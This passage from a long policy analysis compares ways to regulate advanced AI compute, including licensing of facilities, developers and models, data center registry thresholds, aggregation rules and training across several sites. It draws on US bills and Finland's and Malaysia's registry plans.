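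The sponsors have had trouble defining what they want to ban. Their summary, released in early September, defined superintelligence to include any system that matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill they introduced later that month covers systems that outperform humans in most domains, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Officials and developers could argue for months about whether a model met either test, and they might not know until someone had built it.

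The 10^25 threshold for the pause is easier to apply but low. About 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could reach it in four months, so the pause could affect many companies besides the best-known developers. Sanders and Casar don't mention data centers in their summary. Unless the new department required data center operators to report, it would depend on developers and whistleblowers to learn about a forbidden training run on rented chips.

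Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Crowell & Moring expects the next Congress, with its new Democratic majorities, to push for safety rules for the most advanced models, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

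### The reply: data centers are hard to move

Supporters of facility rules reply that a large data center is harder to hide than a developer. A developer can rent chips through a subsidiary or move its headquarters abroad, but a 300 MW campus stays in place and is visible in satellite images. The host government can question the operator even if it has never heard of the developer.

Emergency orders make this information more valuable. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce ordered a developer to stop using a dangerous model, and the developer refused or had already lost control of it. Officials would need to know which data centers were running the model and whom to call at each one. The developer's safety plan might omit some rented sites or be out of date. A registry would supply the contacts, but officials would also need customer records to know which operators to call first.

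The reply is weaker for small sites. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier calculation need only about 1.2 MW of IT power, a load that is easy to overlook in an industrial area. Regulating facilities works best for the largest training runs, and governments already know about the developers behind those runs.

### One training run at three data centers

Suppose an American developer rents 5,000 H100s from each of three operators, in Texas, Ohio and Canada, to train one model. Training across distant sites is possible but more expensive. At half their rated speed, the chips at each site would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^26. The run would exceed a 10^26 threshold even though each operator supplied less than 40 percent of that amount.

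Many facility rules would not cover these three sites. The Biden administration's 2023 order covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues used the same figure for data centers in S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Each site is rated at only about 10^19, so even all three together would fall well short.

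A license threshold of 10^17, like the one in ControlAI's briefing, would cover each site. But US officials would have records only from the Texas and Ohio sites, which together performed about 7.7 × 10^25 operations. Without Canada's records, they might conclude that the run was legal.

If the thresholds were low enough to cover the sites and the model, the three kinds of approval would catch different problems:

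| Problem | Facility license | Developer license | Model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run exceeds 10^26 operations in total | Only if both countries combine their customer records | Yes, if the developer reports honestly | Only after training |
| Poor security in Ohio lets thieves copy the weights | Yes, if inspectors find the weakness | Only if the license covers security at rented sites | No |
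| The finished model could help build a weapon | No | Perhaps, if the license requires tests during training | Yes, if the tests are good enough |
| The developer never releases the model but uses it internally | Only the computing it uses | Yes, if the license covers internal use | Usually not |
| The developer is a foreign company that reports nothing | Yes, at the two US sites, if operators identify their customers | No | Only if it offers the model in the United States |

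Model approval usually doesn't cover internal use because of how laws define release. Under S. 5616, for instance, a developer "deploys" a model only when it gives access to someone outside the company. The developer could use the model for its own research for months before asking for approval, and someone could steal it during that time.

A developer license best fits the company in this example, because officials could ask one party about the whole training run. But they couldn't check the total it reported unless they had something to compare it with.

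### Combining the approaches

The operators' records could provide that comparison. If the developer declared a run of 8 × 10^25 operations and the three operators' records added up to 1.2 × 10^26, officials would see the discrepancy. The developer would have to explain it, though the extra computing might have gone to a different, harmless job.

The 2023 memo proposes a license at each stage of a model's life. Anyone gathering more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need a hardware license. To get one, they would need good cybersecurity and would have to promise to report large training runs. A developer would need another license before starting a run above 10^27 "bit operations". If that means operations weighted by bit length, as in TPP, the threshold is about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers. Independent evaluators would test the finished model before the developer could release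 it. The requirements would be looser for a model that stayed on the company's servers than for one whose weights anyone could download, because the company could still fix a model on its own servers after release.

The memo explains why no single license would be enough. Anyone can upload a model anonymously, so a release license is hard to enforce unless officials already know who is training large models. They can't know that if developers have access to undeclared chips. A developer could also split its training into pieces small enough to avoid the first two licenses, which is why the memo still proposes requiring a review before release.

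According to the memo, the government could impose some of this without a new law by making it a condition of federal contracts and grants. A few companies supply computing to both the government and AI developers, and they would have to pass the conditions on to their customers. This would take at least two years, by the memo's estimate, and would not reach developers whose suppliers do no business with the government.

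S. 5616 was a more modest combination of developer and facility rules. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to follow security and testing standards, and officials could have taken up to 90 days to review a model before release. They could have banned a model that posed serious chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, and anyone who knowingly released a banned model could have gone to prison for up to 10 years. Data center owners would have had to report their sites, and cloud companies and chip sellers would have had to identify their foreign customers.

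The bill's requirements would not have worked well together. Owners would have reported only their name and the site's location, so officials could not have compared computing capacity with developers' claims. The customer checks would also have missed the developer in the example above because it is American. The bill lapsed two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

Another bill, S. 2938 from 2025, would first regulate developers of systems above 10^26 operations and require a later plan with proposals for continuous monitoring of hardware and cloud computing, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*. This order makes sense if developers already report most of what officials need, but it would leave officials without an independent check in the meantime.

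At the international level, Scher and colleagues propose both limits on training and a ban on research that could lead to superintelligence. They include the ban because counting chips could not reveal that a small team had found a much more efficient way to train models.

Other industries already regulate both facilities and products. Drug manufacturers in the United States, for example, register their establishments and list the drugs they make there. McKernon and colleagues cite this practice to argue for a model registry, but it supports registering both models and data centers at least as well. A drug that passes its tests can still be unsafe if the factory is dirty, just as a well-tested model can be dangerous if thieves can copy it from a poorly guarded data center.

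If both developers and facilities are regulated, a company like Google, which develops models in its own data centers, could have to report the same training run twice, as a developer and as an operator. A single agency could avoid this duplication by accepting one report for both purposes.

### The case for no new duty

Opponents of any facility rules think a government should know how it will use information before forcing anyone to supply it. Reporting takes staff time and adds legal fees. Once a list of facilities exists, officials can add questions, then deadlines, then conditions, until operators need permission to build. Opponents also worry that slower construction will help China.

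President Trump shares much of this outlook. At the United Nations in September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described its development as a race, according to Roll Call. A White House plan from earlier that year would speed up permits for data centers and replace many state AI rules with a federal standard, WIBC reports in *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. But his administration has restricted exports and foreign rentals of AI chips, so it objects mainly to controls on computing by American companies at home.

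The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, opposed Sanders's proposed construction freeze (S. 4214). It said a freeze would slow important online services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. It also said American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs and $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. These are arguments against stopping construction, which a registry would not do. The coalition offered to work with policymakers, so it might accept modest reporting requirements.

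Conservative critics worry more about political power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion article about the Sanders and Casar plan, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but warns that a cabinet-level regulator could become politicized. It also cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025 as a reason to doubt that the federal government could manage a harder task, though it concedes that such comparisons prove little.

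Some of the arguments for this position come from research groups that did not reach the same conclusion. The Tax Foundation's warning about investment moving abroad would also apply to an expensive license, and Fist and colleagues share the worry that officials could misuse new powers. The strongest evidence of such misuse comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that wants Congress to regulate advanced models.

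It describes how a voluntary system became something close to model approval in a few weeks. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an AI order stating that the relevant section did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then got approval for a broad launch in July. The administration did not publish its framework, so outsiders could not check whether it treated companies equally.

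The center grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to its secrecy and lack of limits. Still, the episode supports the fear that voluntary arrangements can turn into controls without a vote in Congress. It is weaker evidence against a facility registry, because the administration acted without one, so refusing to list data centers would not have protected Anthropic.

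The cost argument is also weak against a basic registry, since BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to take very little of the industry's time. The argument is much stronger against licensing, because of the cost of delays.

The fear of wider control deserves more weight. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers in November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, so operators can reasonably expect someone to use a registry against them. Congress could answer much of this objection by limiting the registry's uses and barring officials from adding questions without its consent, though a later Congress could remove those limits. Someone who fears political control should be even more worried about model approval, because deciding which models the public may use gives officials far more power over a company than knowing where its facilities are.

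## Which facilities would have to register

Proposals for a registry law set size thresholds that differ by a factor of several thousand. The lowest would cover three servers at a university, while the highest would leave out a site with 49,000 H100s. Some proposals set the threshold in megawatts, and others use the number of chips or their combined speed.

### What to measure

Finland's government uses **installed IT power** as the measure in a registry bill that it sent to Parliament on October 29, 2026. The bill would cover any data center whose computing equipment needs, or will need, at least 0.5 MW. This threshold refers to the IT equipment, not the grid connection (Legal 500, *Data Centre Register Proposal*, 2026). Registration would not be a license. If Parliament passes the bill, it should take effect on April 1, 2027.

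Officials can check IT power fairly easily, using meters or the ratings of the electrical equipment. But IT power doesn't show what the equipment is for, so a bank's servers and a cluster of 400 H100s can look the same. That matters little to Finland, which is mainly worried about electricity supply and prices, according to dawn.fi's *Hallitus esittää datakeskusrekisterin perustamista* (2026). The 0.5 MW threshold apparently comes from energy law too. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi energiatehokkuuslain muuttamisesta*, a 2024 draft bill to carry out the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, used the same figure.

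The size of a site's **grid connection** is the easiest measure to check, because the grid company has a signed contract. But the connection also has to supply the cooling, and companies often ask for more than they need at first, so a site with a 50 MW connection might use 10 MW for years. A site with its own gas turbines might need hardly any connection. The two US bills discussed below avoid this last problem by counting a site's rated capacity or peak load, wherever the electricity comes from.

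Finland would require operators to register within 30 days of signing a grid connection agreement, and always before construction. A September draft tied registration to the investment decision, according to Mondaq's *Finland Proposes A New Data Centre Register* (2026). The new deadline is easier to enforce because officials can ask the grid company for the contract date but can't see when a company decides to invest.

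A law could base registration on chip count, which inspectors can check by counting servers and comparing serial numbers with sales records. Because chips differ in speed, the law would need to convert counts to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It would also need to list which chips count. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, consider only specialized AI chips and leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors to later research. A registry with the same list would miss a warehouse full of consumer GPUs. In a colocation building, the operator would also have to ask every tenant what it had installed.

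**FLOP/s** comes closest to measuring what people worried about dangerous training runs want to know. Anyone who knows which chips a site has can calculate it in minutes. Its main weakness is that a chip's speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic, so the same chip has several FLOP/s figures.

**Total processing performance (TPP).** TPP largely solves the precision problem, and chipmakers already calculate it for US export controls. But it doesn't measure memory. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or H200s, although the H200 has more and faster memory, which helps it run large models. In a January rule on sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) therefore set limits on both TPP (below 21,000 per chip) and memory bandwidth (below 6,500 gigabytes per second). A registry could ask for both figures.

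**Network speed.** Ten thousand chips with slow connections can run a model that answers customers' questions, but they can't efficiently train one large model in the usual way. The U.S. Department of Commerce therefore suggested in 2024 that machines should count as part of a cluster only if their connections are faster than 300 gigabits per second. Inspectors can determine the speed from the cables and switches, but an operator can replace them quickly. This makes network speed better for deciding which machines belong together than for deciding whether a site is large enough to register.

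### The thresholds in common units

The table below converts the main thresholds into H100-equivalents and megawatts. The conversions assume 1.2 kW of IT power per H100, plus 30 percent (the midpoint of Epoch AI's range) for cooling and other overhead. Where a threshold is in FLOP/s, the lower figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic and the higher 16-bit.

| Proposal | Threshold | H100-equivalents | IT power | Whole site |
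|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 16 | 0.02 MW | 0.025 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*, lower | 10^17 FLOP/s | 50–100 | 0.06–0.12 MW | 0.08–0.16 MW |
| Finland's bill | 0.5 MW of IT power | 420 | 0.5 MW | 0.65 MW |
| US rule, November 2026 | 12 million TPP | 760 | 0.9 MW | 1.2 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human*, lower | 10^18 FLOP/s | 500–1,000 | 0.6–1.2 MW | 0.8–1.6 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper | 10^19 FLOP/s | 5,000–10,000 | 6–12 MW | 8–16 MW |
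| S. 4214 | 20 MW | 13,000 | 15 MW | 20 MW |
| H.R. 9183 | 50 MW | 32,000 | 38 MW | 50 MW |
| *Keep the Future Human*, upper | 10^20 FLOP/s | 50,000–100,000 | 61–121 MW | 79–158 MW |
| US order, 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | 50,000–100,000 | 61–121 MW | 79–158 MW |

The figures in the table serve different purposes. The upper figures in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* are limits on what anyone may run, and the November rule counts only the computing that a data center supplies to certain foreign customers.

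The power figures are approximate. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder conversion of 10,000 H100-equivalents to 10 MW. On the table's assumptions, 10 MW would supply about 8,300 H100s if it all went to the computing equipment, or about 6,400 if it also had to run the cooling. A law should set its threshold in one unit and define exactly what that unit includes.

S. 4214, the U.S. Senate bill that would freeze data center construction, is harder to convert because it has two tests, and a site counts if it meets either one. The first covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. The second covers sites that exceed 20 MW and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling on their hardware. The rack requirement is a good way to identify AI equipment. Two ordinary H100 servers use about 19 kilowatts and a 72-chip Blackwell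 rack uses about 125, so most operators of modern AI hardware would meet it. But the first test has no minimum size, so officials could use it to include a 2 MW site.

The threshold in H.R. 9183 might also rise. Broadband Breakfast asks whether the new Democratic majority in the House would keep it at 50 MW or adopt the 100 MW threshold from H.R. 9340, the bill on grid costs. The higher threshold would exclude a site with 60,000 H100s, which the 2023 order would have covered if officials had measured its speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

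### The precision problem

In 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed covering clusters with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 "computational operations" per second for AI training, but it did not specify the numerical precision, in bits, of those operations.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s. In 16-bit arithmetic, each chip performs about 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the cluster's speed is:

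100,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 = 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s

That is 1 percent below the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, it is:

100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 = 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s

Now the same cluster's speed is almost twice the threshold. The company could argue that its developers train in 16-bit arithmetic. Officials could reply that "theoretical maximum" means the highest speed the chips can reach. Newer chips, such as Blackwell, can also use 4-bit arithmetic, so the two sides could dispute a third figure too.

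The proposal does settle a related problem. Chipmakers sometimes advertise a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip many of the numbers because they are zero. The proposal excludes this "sparsity", so officials would use the "dense" speed, which assumes no skipping. Both calculations above also use the dense speed.

TPP gives one answer for the H100:

16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

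The cluster has about 1.58 billion TPP either way, but drafters have to decide where to put the threshold. If they meant 10^20 operations on 16-bit numbers, the threshold should be 1.6 billion TPP, and the cluster is just below it. If they meant 8-bit numbers, it should be 800 million, and the cluster is well above it. Drafters would make that choice once, in the law, so operators could not make it themselves.

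Some chips run more than twice as fast when they process numbers half as long, so their TPP depends on the bit length. A registry law should require operators to report the highest value.

### When several buildings count as one

A company could avoid almost any threshold by dividing a site into small enough pieces, at least on paper. Aggregation rules are meant to prevent this, and each proposal has a different one.

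The 2023 order counted machines in a single data center if their network connections exceeded 100 Gbit/s. In 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on a version that raised the threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. The machines had to be "transitively connected", which means that if A has a fast connection to B, and B has one to C, all three are in the cluster even if A and C have no direct connection.

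Finnish officials would add together buildings in the same overall project and any known expansions, according to Hannes Snellman's *Finland Proposes New Data Center Register* (2026). A company that opens a 0.3 MW hall and plans two more of the same size would have to register at the start, because the three halls will need 0.9 MW. Mondaq reported that the September draft referred to "technically and functionally integrated buildings". The new wording, if Hannes Snellman describes it accurately, is harder to avoid, since two halls could have separate power and cooling and still belong to one project. However, counting only "known" expansions gives companies a reason to delay writing down their plans.

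Both US bills count buildings together if they are on one site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites". S. 4214 does so only if a single company or companies under common control own or operate them. S. 4727, the Senate version of H.R. 9183, has no such condition.

The November 2026 rule adds up the computing in "linked data centers", whatever the distance between them.

The next table applies these rules to two cases. The first is a campus of three buildings, each with a peak load of 8 MW and 5,000 H100s. The second is two sites 500 km apart, joined by fiber, each with a peak load of 47 MW and 30,000 H100s. For S. 4214, the table uses only the 20 MW test, on the assumption that the AI hardware is dense enough to meet it.

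| Rule | Three buildings on one campus | Two distant sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2024 proposal | Not covered | Covered in 8-bit arithmetic, if the fiber is fast enough to count |
| Finland's bill | Covered, as one project | Covered, probably as two projects |
| S. 4214 | Covered if one company owns or operates all three | Each covered on its own |
| H.R. 9183 | Not covered, at 24 MW | Covered only if fiber makes them "connected" |
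| November 2026 rule | Depends on the customers | Depends on the customers, with shared work counted together |

Under S. 4214, whether the campus's three buildings count as one site depends on who owns them. If one company owns all three, they count as a single 24 MW site, even if the company leases them to three different operators. If three unrelated companies each own and run a building, they count as three 8 MW sites, all below the threshold. A developer could arrange this by selling the buildings to separate investors, though officials might still cover them as AI sites operating "at scale".

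A rule with no ownership test prevents this but creates another problem. Suppose the campus had seven such buildings, totaling 56 MW, each with a different operator. Together they would exceed the threshold in S. 4727, which requires a report from any "entity that operates" an AI data center. But no single company operates all seven, and the bill doesn't specify whether each operator must report its own building or someone must report the whole group. An operator could also have to start reporting to the federal government because its neighbor added a building. A sensible rule would have each operator report its own part and require the campus owner to identify the operators.

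Whether the two distant sites count as one facility depends largely on the words "otherwise connected". An ordinary network link can't be enough, because almost every data center is connected to the internet and they would all be one facility. Since the phrase follows "contiguous" and "adjacent", a court might decide that "connected" means a physical link such as a shared road or power line. It might also accept a private fiber line that lets both sites work on one training run. The court's decision would determine whether H.R. 9183 covered 60,000 H100s or none.

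A network speed test also leaves it unclear whether linked sites count as one cluster, because the 2024 proposal doesn't say whether to measure the whole line or each machine's share. Suppose the fiber between the sites carries 10,000 Gbit/s. That is far above the threshold of 300 Gbit/s, so the sites seem to form one cluster. But if 2,000 servers share the line, each gets 5 Gbit/s, and the operator could argue that the sites are far below the threshold.

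The November rule would combine the sites if they work together, but law firms describe the test differently. Morrison Foerster says linked data centers are those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. In the National Law Review account, they need only share computing resources or workloads. If the first description is accurate, an operator might avoid having its sites combined by not copying data between them.

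The difference could matter even on one campus. Suppose the three buildings are in Japan and a Chinese company rents 300 H100s in each. The company would have about 4.7 million TPP in each building and 14.2 million in total, so the rental would exceed the 12 million threshold only if the buildings were counted together. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies comment on the aggregation rule and consider separating the computing they supply to these customers from the rest.

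### Why fixed thresholds go out of date

As chips become more efficient, a site can do more computing before it reaches a power threshold, but it needs less power to reach a speed threshold. A site with H100s gets about 830 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, while Stargate Abilene gets about 1,240. A site just below the 50 MW reporting threshold in H.R. 9183 could therefore hold 32,000 H100-equivalents with H100s, or nearly 48,000 with hardware like Abilene's.

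A threshold in FLOP/s covers smaller buildings as chips improve. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic takes about 61 MW of IT power with H100s and 41 MW with hardware like Abilene's. In 2024, the Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks average 159 MW of IT power. A few very large sites raise that average, but a threshold that once covered only the largest clusters would now cover many others.

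The largest sites also grow so fast that a fixed threshold soon falls far behind them. The record for computing capacity currently doubles every seven months. At that rate, a threshold set at a tenth of the record will be at a hundredth of it in just under two years. This is a reason to raise the threshold regularly if the registry is meant to follow the leading developers, because officials will otherwise spend most of their time on sites that no longer matter much.

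Better algorithms are a reason to lower the registration threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, their threshold of 16 H100s should fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years, and no registry could keep up with that for long.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what the registry is for. Officials can let it rise as the largest sites grow if they want to know where the most advanced models come from, but they have to lower it to find every site that could train a model with a particular known danger. At some point, that second goal will also require other tools.

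### Training across several sites

A per-site threshold also becomes less useful if developers can train one model across several sites. They have a commercial reason to try, because a single location may not have enough power, cooling or space. At the Supercomputing 2026 conference, Ohio State University researchers described networks designed for this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Engineers use "scale-up" networks to join chips in tightly integrated systems and "scale-out" networks to join servers and racks, usually in one data center. The newer "scale-across" networks join buildings, campuses or regions.

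Google introduced one such design, Virgo, in 2026 and intends to treat a whole campus as a single system. Cisco and Marvell are developing routers, switching chips and optical equipment for longer distances.

Distance between sites can still slow training. Light takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel through 500 km of fiber, and network congestion can add more delay. The amount of data is often a bigger problem. A model with a trillion parameters, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up 16 trillion bits. Sending it once over a 1,000 Gbit/s line takes 16 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange that much data after every step, the chips could spend more time waiting than working.

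Developers can reduce the waiting by exchanging data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their copies. In this example, an exchange after every 100 steps would add 16 seconds to 1,000 seconds of training, or less than 2 percent. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse, so developers can't put off exchanges indefinitely. But with this method, sites can train a model jointly over a much slower connection. A rule that counts sites together only if they have very fast connections would miss some of the sites where combined counting matters most.

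Adding up all the computing that works on the same job, whatever the company's reason for spreading it out, would be better than banning deliberate splitting. A ban might be enough if companies split their clusters only to avoid regulation. But when they do it to find more electricity, officials would have a hard time proving any intent to evade.

### Keeping a threshold useful

The simplest remedy is to let an agency revise the threshold. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions, and the department promised to do so "as appropriate", without setting a date. S. 4214 and S. 4727 write their megawatt figures into the definition, so Congress would have to amend the law to change them. That is too slow for an industry whose largest site more than triples its computing capacity in a year.

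An annual review of the threshold seems like the minimum. Congress could also bar the agency from lowering the threshold below a set level, such as 1 MW, without a new vote of Congress. This would reassure operators who fear that a registry of giant campuses will gradually expand to include every server room.

Another remedy is a relative threshold, such as 5 percent of the capacity of the country's largest site. With Colossus 2 as the largest, that would be about 74,000 H100-equivalents, and it would double in seven months if the trend continued. The registry would stay focused on the leading sites without a new decision. But operators can't be expected to know one another's capacity, so the agency would have to publish the threshold in TPP, perhaps every six months. The law should also keep sites on the list once they register. Otherwise, a site could drop out because a competitor built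 a bigger one, even though its own chips were as capable as before.

A relative threshold does not account for better algorithms, so it suits only a registry that tracks the leading developers. A registry with several tiers could serve other purposes too. Sites above 1 MW of IT power, or about 830 H100s, might file a short form with their location, operator, power and total TPP. Those above 160 million TPP, or about 10,000 H100s, would have to provide more detail, and the largest might report quarterly. Officials could use electricity records, which are easy to check, to find sites that should have filed the short form, and count chips only at the larger sites.

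Tiers would also make evasion less attractive. With a single threshold at 50 MW, a company that builds 49 MW avoids every duty. If it already has to file a short form at 1 MW, it gains much less by staying below 50 MW.

The drawback of a low first tier is that it would bring in many ordinary data centers. Hannes Snellman reports that the Finnish government expects its registry to cost about €10,000 for each data center operator or owner that files. That is trivial compared with the roughly $13 million that 400 H100s would cost at 2025 prices, but a small web-hosting company might resent it. If 5,000 American data centers each paid that much, the total would be €50 million, compared with about $1 million a year for the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal. To justify a low threshold in the United States, the short form would have to be much simpler than Finland's.

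None of these tiers would cover a company that trains one model at several sites, each below the threshold. A second rule could cover it by adding up each company's capacity. An operator with more than, say, 50,000 H100-equivalents across all its sites would have to list every site above 1 MW, including both of the 47 MW sites in the earlier example. This would work when one company runs all the sites. If a developer rents from several unrelated operators, officials would have to add up the developer's use across them, as the November rule does for Chinese companies, and each operator would have to know who its customers are.

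## What operators would declare and how it could be checked

Suppose an investment fund owns a data center in Malaysia and a local company operates it. A cloud company rents a hall there, fills it with 20,000 H100s and rents those out to AI developers. Each of these parties has only some of the information a government might want.

### What each item tells officials

Officials can use the names of the owner, the operator and whoever controls them to learn whom to question and whether a foreign state or a sanctioned company owns or controls the site. The operator knows its own shareholders and its landlord, but it may not know who controls the cloud company.

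Location is the easiest item, since everyone involved knows it. Grid planners can use it to match the site to a substation, and officials can check the address against the building permit.

Operators would declare a site's intended use, which shows whether it is likely to train models, run them for customers or store a bank's records. Only the developers really know the use, and their answer can change from month to month. Operators may also have a reason to describe it misleadingly. Finland, for example, plans to rank requests for grid connections partly by purpose, according to Hannes Snellman's *Finland's Data Center Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Officials could check whether a company describes the same use to the registry and to the grid company.

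A declaration needs several power figures. The size of the grid connection shows how far the site could grow, the installed IT power shows how much hardware it can run now, and average consumption shows how busy that hardware is. The operator knows the size of the grid connection and probably meters each tenant's consumption for billing, but it may need the tenant's help with the installed IT power.

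Chip types and numbers matter most to officials watching for dangerous training runs, but a data center's operator may not know them. If the tenant is a cloud company that bought its own servers, it may never have told the operator what is inside them. Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company whose activities the authorities are now checking, was a tenant that brought in its own servers and AI chips, according to *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners*.

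The network determines whether the 20,000 chips can efficiently train one large model together. The cloud company knows how it connected its servers, while the operator may know only about the fiber lines entering the building.

The operator can list its tenants because it has a lease with each of them. But the list would include the cloud company and not the developers using the chips.

The data center operator and the cloud company would both need to answer security questions. The operator's engineers might control the cooling from Kuala Lumpur while the cloud company's staff manage the servers from another country. If only the operator filed a declaration, officials would not learn about the servers' foreign administrators.

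Expansion plans give the grid company time to prepare and give officials notice that computing capacity is about to grow. The operator knows when the next hall will open, but the tenant decides when to install more chips.

A single form for the operator therefore won't work at a site like this. It would be better for the operator to declare the building, its power and its tenants, and for each large tenant to declare its chips, network and customers. Officials could then compare the two. If the tenant declared 20,000 H100s in a hall with only 10 MW of IT power, at least one declaration would have to be wrong.

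### Finland's registry bill

Finland's bill, HE 282/2026, would require a great deal of information and place nearly all of the duty on the operator. It covers data centers with at least 0.5 MW of IT power, whether planned, under construction or in operation. Smaller ones could register voluntarily.

New projects would have 30 days after signing a grid connection agreement to file. Sites that already have an agreement, are under construction or are running when the law takes effect would have until June 30, 2027. If a site had no operator yet, the owner would file.

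The declaration would identify the company carrying out the project and whoever controls the data center, according to Legal 500. It would give the location, intended use, timetable, capacity, electricity and water use, backup power, plans for waste heat and the site's ability to reduce demand when the grid needs it. Operators would also have to forecast their electricity demand for five years and describe the infrastructure they will need. A September draft also asked for floor areas and the expected effect on jobs (Mondaq, 2026).

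Some of the questions concern security. Operators would have to name the countries from which anyone maintains the site's technology or administers it remotely, and declare any obligation to disclose information to countries outside the EU. They would also state whether the owner, the operator or a controlling company falls under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive.

Legal 500's non-exhaustive list does not mention chip types, chip numbers or tenants, which fits the Finnish bill's focus on electricity supply and prices. Officials might know that a site has 40 MW of IT power without knowing whether it holds 33,000 H100s or only ordinary servers. Dawn.fi reports that Sakari Puisto, the minister for economic affairs, said the government could use the declared information to consider further measures.

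After registering, operators would have 60 days to report a new owner, operator or controlling party, and 30 days to report that a project or data center had started, stopped or restarted. They would generally have to give advance notice of significant changes to a site's size or nature, though some changes in IT power would be exempt.

The National Emergency Supply Agency would run the registry and publish national summaries every quarter, the first by September 30, 2027. It could share details of individual sites with grid companies and certain public bodies. Operators would cover the registry's costs through fees, which the government will set by decree.

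If an operator failed to file, the agency could set a deadline and threaten a fine for missing it. It could not inspect the premises, prevent or suspend a project, or shut down a data center, as Hannes Snellman explains.

The agency would therefore have to check declarations from a distance. It could ask the grid company for the size of the connection and compare the declared energy figures with those that operators already report to the EU. Another Finnish authority, the Energy Authority, may be able to go further. The Government proposed in 2024 to give it rights to obtain information from data centers and to inspect them, and Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 150/2024 vp* (2024) records Parliament's approval of the resulting law. But the law's purpose was to supervise energy efficiency, so inspectors might not be able to use it to count chips.

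A separate law on foreign investment could create a power to refuse some projects. The government's draft would require foreign investors to get a permit for data centers with a potential capacity of 100 MW or more, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi*. The Emergency Supply Agency would also handle the first stage of the permit process, so it might use operators' registry entries for more than statistics.

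### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia is more interested in chips because it is under pressure to stop companies from using the country to get around US export controls. On November 12, 2026, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said a new law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know where each site is, who operates it and which large cloud company is behind it, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026). Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, and 55 of them are operating.

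Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and then re-exported them. Later that month he said he had not yet seen documents showing that tenants had done this, and that investigators would examine customs declarations and shipping manifests (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*). Investigators could use a registry to see how many chips should still be in each building.

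The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that Johari has since narrowed the plan to GPUs subject to US export controls. That limit makes sense for catching smugglers, but the registry would be a poor measure of Malaysia's total computing capacity. Its contents would also depend on US policy. If the United States stopped controlling a chip, Malaysian operators could apparently stop declaring it, even though its computing power would be unchanged.

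The ministry does not yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said operators had never had to disclose this information and that most had confidentiality agreements with their clients. He added that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Malaysia could override the confidentiality agreements by law, but the law would also need to bind the tenants, directly or through their leases.

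Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to introduce its data center bill in Parliament in 2027, while the US rule gives operators with large Chinese customers until mid-February to get a license. Some operators may therefore have to give US officials information about their customers before Malaysian officials have any power to request it.

Johari did not say whether operators would have to report chip models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. If operators reported only the total number of chips, a tenant could replace new chips with the same number of older ones and the declaration would still be accurate.

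### How far records can confirm a chip count

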